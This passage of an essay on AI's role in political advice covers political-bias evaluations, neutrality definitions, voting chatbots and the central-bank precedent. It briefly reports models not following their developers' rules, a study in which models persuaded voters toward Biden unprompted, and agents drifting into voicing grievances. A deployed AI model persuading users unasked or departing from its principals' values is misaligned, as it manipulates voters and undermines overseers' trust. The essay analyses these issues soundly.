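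A model may also break rules that its maker doesn't change. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79% of the time, with lower scores on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. Both models have since been replaced, but OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully follow its Model Spec either.

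### How companies measure political even-handedness

Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. An AI grader judges whether the model helped equally well with both. In results published in November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the two sides evenly in 97% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, according to The Decoder. Meta's Llama 4 did so in 66%.

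The scores depend on what the grader counts as even-handed. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 and the original grader disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. If one resident asks for an essay against the lower limit and gets a paragraph saying the issue is complicated, while a neighbour gets a full essay in favour, the first resident has received less help, even if no sentence in either reply is biased.

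OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a different method. The researchers wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, and worded the questions on each topic in several ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. They looked for behaviour such as expressing personal political opinions, covering only one side, or amplifying a user's emotional language. The company reported 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed any sign of bias.

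The rate of bias in ChatGPT's political answers could be much higher than that last figure, because most people use ChatGPT for other things. If 1% of its responses were about politics, almost 1% of those could be biased without the total exceeding 0.01%. The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* also says that the company never really defines bias. OpenAI's working definition is a list of behaviours, and the article is right that avoiding them is different from seeking the truth. A model could pass both companies' tests and still overestimate every harm of immigration, as long as it did so calmly and for users of all parties. Shuffled data or scored forecasts would be better ways to find such an error.

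### Why neutrality can only be approximated

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) rejects several simple definitions of neutrality. An AI can't aim to have no effect on people's beliefs, since it would have to lie to anyone whose mind the truth might change. Accuracy isn't enough, because people can deceive others with true statements. Stray finds "objectivity" too incoherent to be useful. Refusing to answer isn't neutral either. If the town's AI declined to discuss the speed limit, residents who wanted to keep it would benefit, because a campaign for change has more to explain.

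No selection or wording of the facts will seem fair to everyone, so Stray proposes a standard that an AI can meet to varying degrees, which he calls maximum equal approval. On a controversial topic, the same percentage of people on each side should say that the AI's answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible.

Suppose the AI could describe the speed limit dispute in three ways:

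| Answer | Drivers who call it fair | Cyclists who call it fair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% |
| B | 65% | 65% |
| C | 40% | 40% |

Answer A has the highest average approval, at 70%, but cyclists like it much more than drivers do. Stray's rule selects B, the more popular of the two answers that cyclists and drivers like equally.

The rule works less well for forecasts. If most drivers wrongly believed that lower limits never save lives, they might consider any answer that included the figure of 5 deaths averted unfair. The AI could equalise approval only by making the forecast vaguer or by lowering cyclists' approval too. A town could use residents' approval to choose which outcomes the AI reports and how it words them, and score the numbers against what later happens. Someone would still have to decide who belongs to each side, and a resident who neither drives nor cycles might belong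 to none.

### What voters ask chatbots

People already ask chatbots about elections. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 people in Britain and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot in the week before the 2024 election to find information relevant to their vote. In experiments, talking to a chatbot improved political knowledge about as much as searching the internet. This is the kind of factual help that the division of labour would assign to AI.

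Some voters want the chatbot to name a party. Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority gave four chatbots profiles of imaginary voters and asked which party each voter should choose. More than half the time, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first, even for profiles that matched other parties. *Building Political Superintelligence* describes a similar result from Japan, where models advised left-wing voters to support the Communist Party. The models could apparently read plenty of material on that party's website but little from other parties or the established newspapers.

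These were largely factual mistakes. Once someone has defined closeness, a facts-only adviser could answer the factual question of which party's programme is closest to a voter's stated opinions. But defining closeness requires a value judgment. A voter who agrees with one party on nine minor issues and with another on abortion may feel much closer to the second. An adviser that counted every issue equally would choose the first, and would be making the same kind of value judgment that equal weights hid in the Denver bullet study.

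The best evidence on how far people follow a chatbot is *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), an experiment by Potter and colleagues that Stray cites. In it, 935 registered American voters talked with language models about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The models spoke more favourably of Biden, although nobody had told them to persuade anyone, and his lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. A shift of that size could decide a close election, but the researchers measured intentions just after the conversation, and the effects of persuasion by AI usually fade. None of these studies measured how many people follow a direct recommendation. People also ignore chatbots when it suits them. Scott Alexander complains in Astral Codex Ten that smart people who build or invest in AI post claims online that their own AI would call false.

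### Alexander's proposal

Alexander is glad that companies keep their chatbots from preaching, but he regrets that AI has no opinions on the questions where better thinking could matter most. If companies are careless in letting AI have opinions, he expects it to express those of the company, the government that regulates the company, or whoever can organise a boycott.

He proposes using forecasts instead. An AI asked how to vote in the next presidential election should describe what the world might look like under J. D. Vance and under Gavin Newsom, then discuss with the user which would be better, without naming a candidate itself. If one world had a recession and the other a boom, that might settle the matter. Similarly, an AI asked "Should I marry this person?" would estimate the chance of divorce within five years.

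This is close to a facts-only adviser, and it is more useful than "As an AI, I don't have an opinion." Companies could also defend it more easily than an endorsement, because the forecaster's record would be public. On long-term questions, such as what mass immigration does to a society over decades, Alexander isn't sure an AI would do better than the thoughtful people his readers already trust.

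The proposal has other limits. As with any facts-only adviser, nobody can check the AI's forecast for the option voters reject, and the AI chooses which outcomes to mention. Some reasons for voting also don't concern outcomes. A resident might refuse to support a mayor who lied to the council, even if the mayor's second term would probably go well.

AIs may also disagree about a candidate, either because one has made an error or because a company or government has biased it. Alexander would then trust the AI that wins money from the others on prediction markets, or the market price itself. That helps with questions such as whether there will be a recession, but traders can't bet on whether Vance would be a great president until someone has defined "great".

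Most users will eventually ask which candidate the AI would choose. Instead of giving a verdict, it can answer with a conditional statement, such as "If preventing a death is worth more to you than 200,000 hours of travel, Smith's policy is better on those two outcomes." Whether this statement is true doesn't depend on the AI's opinion of Smith. It also gives Ann and Bob the information they need, although residents who want a quick answer may find it irritating.

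### When the AI predicts your values

An AI limited to conditional answers could still make value judgments for a resident. "How would I vote if I had read everything about this?" is a factual question, but an AI that answered it would effectively be choosing how the resident weighs competing values.

Researchers have already used AI to represent people's political views. In an experiment by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 learned about people's opinions and wrote short statements meant to represent them. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reports that 84% of participants said their assigned statement on abortion policy captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Other researchers have trained models to predict how individual Brazilians would vote on policies, so that the models could stand in for them. A council could score such predictions against real votes.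 The AI would then have a public track record on values, or at least on what people's values are.

A record like that would tempt a busy resident to let the AI vote for her. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new Model Spec that addresses this temptation. The model may consider how a user would respond to further information, and may raise points the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI applies the same principle to predictions about what society should choose. This is the right rule for the town, because a prediction of Ann's vote uses only what she has said and done so far. Counting it as her vote would take away her chance to hear Bob's argument and change her mind.

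AI delegates also have practical faults. *Building Political Superintelligence* reports an experiment in which an AI gave much the same advice on shareholder votes as professional advisers, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily reversed its recommendation. In another experiment, agents given repetitive, grinding work were more likely to start voicing grievances in Marxist terms. A delegate that started with Ann's values might therefore not keep them.

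Developers may well fix these faults. Lazar and Manuali's case for keeping language models out of formal democratic decisions would still apply, because it rests partly on the view that taking part has value apart from the result. They also argue that where people have unequal power and deep disagreements, a society needs fair and transparent procedures to reconcile them, which nobody should be tempted to replace. They are much more positive about AI in informal public life, where people look for information and hold leaders to account.

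### From trust about facts to trust about values

An AI that kept getting better might give people a good reason, and not just a temptation, to widen its role:

1. The AI is reliable on every kind of question where people can check its answers.
2. A source that is reliable wherever people can check it is probably reliable on similar questions where they can't.
3. Questions about values are similar enough to the questions people can check.
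4. People have reason to defer to a source that is probably reliable.
5. So citizens have reason to defer to the AI on values.

Premise 1 isn't true yet. AI matches the best human forecasters on short-term questions, but there is less evidence that it can predict the effects of policies. The premise could become true, so a defence of limiting AI to facts shouldn't depend on AI's current weaknesses.

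Everyone relies on premise 2. In the seventeenth century, people could test a telescope by looking at a distant ship and waiting for it to reach port. This gave them some reason to believe what the telescope showed of Jupiter's moons, because they were using the same lenses. The town also relies on the premise when it trusts a ten-year forecast because of the AI's record on one-year forecasts.

The argument is weakest at premise 3. Suppose a resident at first thinks three descriptions of the AI are equally likely, and the AI then makes a thousand excellent forecasts.

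| The AI is | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Good on facts and values | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Good on facts only | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Bad on both | 1/3 | almost 0 |

The record of good forecasts raises the chance that the AI is good on values from 1/3 to 1/2, because it rules out an AI that is bad at everything. Another million good forecasts would leave that chance at 1/2, since an AI that is good only on facts would have made them too. To learn more about the AI's values, the resident needs evidence that distinguishes an AI that is good on both facts and values from one that is good only on facts.

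An AI could realistically be good on facts but not on values. Developers can train a model's forecasts on actual outcomes, but they train its values on people's ratings and on documents their company wrote. A fault in the ratings might never show up in the forecasts. An excellent economist can likewise be selfish or cruel.

A defender of the argument can reply that thinking well about values takes some of the same skills. Many bad moral judgments rest on false beliefs about what an action will do or what other people feel, and an AI with better information would avoid those. So the resident might reasonably start with more than 1/3 in the first row. But Ann and Bob agree on every fact, so an AI couldn't use these skills to tell which of them has the right weight.

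Moral reasoning does have partial checks, such as consistency. Suppose the AI answers that averting a death is worth 200,000 hours of travel, and that a lost night's sleep is as bad as 4 extra hours. A death should then be as bad as 50,000 lost nights of sleep. If the AI gives 10,000 when asked directly, at least one of its three answers is wrong. Residents could also swap the groups in a question and see whether the answer changes, much as Anthropic does with its pairs of political requests.

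Another check is to test the AI on clear moral cases. Researchers might train a model only on texts from before 1700, when few people in power objected to slavery, and see whether it concluded that slavery was wrong. If it did, that would be strong evidence of moral insight. But this kind of test only works for questions whose answers people are now sure of, and nobody is sure how many hours of driving averting a death is worth.

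An AI that failed these checks would deserve little trust on values, but one that passed could still assign almost any weight in a disputed question. Ann's 100,000 hours and Bob's 500,000 can each be part of a consistent set of values, and a set that counts visitors' deaths for nothing can be consistent too. The checks distinguish good moral reasoners from bad ones better than the forecasts do, but they give no way to choose between two good reasoners who disagree.

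Citizens can't check one another any better, yet they take moral advice from friends. Premise 4 is acceptable if it means that Ann may listen to an AI in the same way. The town as a whole has less reason to do so, because if all 50,000 residents adopted one model's weights, an error that no check had caught would decide every vote, and the company could change those weights in its next revision. The argument gives people a reason to let a very capable AI take part in their moral discussions, but not yet a reason to skip those discussions.

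### Donahue's objection

Suppose all these gaps closed, and AI were more likely than any person or group to make correct political decisions. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, the philosopher Sean Donahue (2025) asks what would still be wrong with letting such an AI rule. He argues that the most popular objections to rule by the wise don't apply to it. For example, one familiar objection is that human experts would favour their own class, but an AI has no class to favour.

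His own objection is that under such rule a people would have too little opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together, though individuals could still be kind or brave in private. A country that abolishes an unjust law after decades of argument has achieved something as a country. If an AI had repealed the law on the first day, the citizens couldn't take credit for it.

The objection doesn't get weaker as AI improves, so it can support a limit that is meant to last. It also explains why the limit should fall between facts and values. Suppose a town learns from an AI that 5 people will die unless it lowers its speed limit, and so lowers it. The town has still decided for itself that those lives are worth the extra travel time. If it had asked the AI for the right decision and obeyed, much less of the achievement would be its own, even if nobody had forced it.

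But the value of collective achievement must be limited. If an AI could have ended slavery a century earlier, hardly anyone would ask the slaves to wait so that the nation could learn to do it unaided. Donahue's point seems enough to decide ordinary questions, where a somewhat worse choice does limited damage, but not to justify a catastrophe. Residents will disagree about how much damage a town should accept in order to govern itself, since that too depends on how they weigh competing values.

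### The precedent of central banks

Democracies have placed a similar limit on experts for decades. In 1994 the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished a central bank's freedom to choose its aims (goal independence) from its freedom to choose how to pursue them (instrument independence). Since 1997 the Bank of England has had only instrument independence. The government sets the target, now 2% inflation, and a committee at the Bank sets interest rates to reach it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter to the finance minister.

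The arrangement has survived several changes of government and a financial crisis. Central bankers set the interest rate, so they have more power than an adviser who only supplies facts. That makes the survival of the limit more encouraging, although they have overstepped it several times.

Some central banks have partly chosen their own goals. American law requires the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices but gives no number for either, and in 2012 the Fed decided that stable prices meant 2% inflation. European treaties require the European Central Bank to maintain price stability but don't define it. The bank first defined it as inflation below 2%, then in 2021 adopted a target of 2%, treating inflation below the target as just as bad as inflation above it. "Prices are stable" is a mixed claim, and experts defined it because politicians had left it undefined.

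Even with an exact inflation target, the central bank still has to decide how much weight to give different harms. If inflation is 6% and the target is 2%, the bank can lower it quickly and put more people out of work, or slowly and let savings lose more of their value, and the target doesn't determine which is worse.

Emergencies widened the role further. After the financial crisis of 2008, central banks bought huge amounts of government bonds. This supported the economy but also raised the prices of shares and houses, which helped people who already owned them. In August 2011, when investors would not lend to Italy at affordable rates, the European Central Bank's president and his designated successor wrote to the Italian prime minister calling for changes to pensions, wage bargaining and the rules on dismissing workers. The bank began buying Italian bonds days later. Governments had given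 the bank an aim to pursue, but it was now telling one of them what to do when that government badly needed its help.

Politicians have also broken the limit by interfering with central banks. Richard Nixon pressed the Federal Reserve's chairman for low interest rates before the 1972 election, and Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021.

Elected governments could reduce the first kind of slippage by giving their experts exact goals, as Britain did. A town would do the same by defining the outcomes it wants forecast and deciding beforehand what the AI should say when residents ask which policy is best. Writing these terms into a local law or a contract would be safer than relying on the developer's own rules, which the developer can change at any time. Emergencies are harder to prepare for. In a flood, the council may have an hour to decide whether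 to evacuate a district, and the AI that has just forecast the water level will be the obvious adviser to ask. The council could at least decide in advance how much risk to life should trigger an evacuation, so that during the flood it needs only the forecast.
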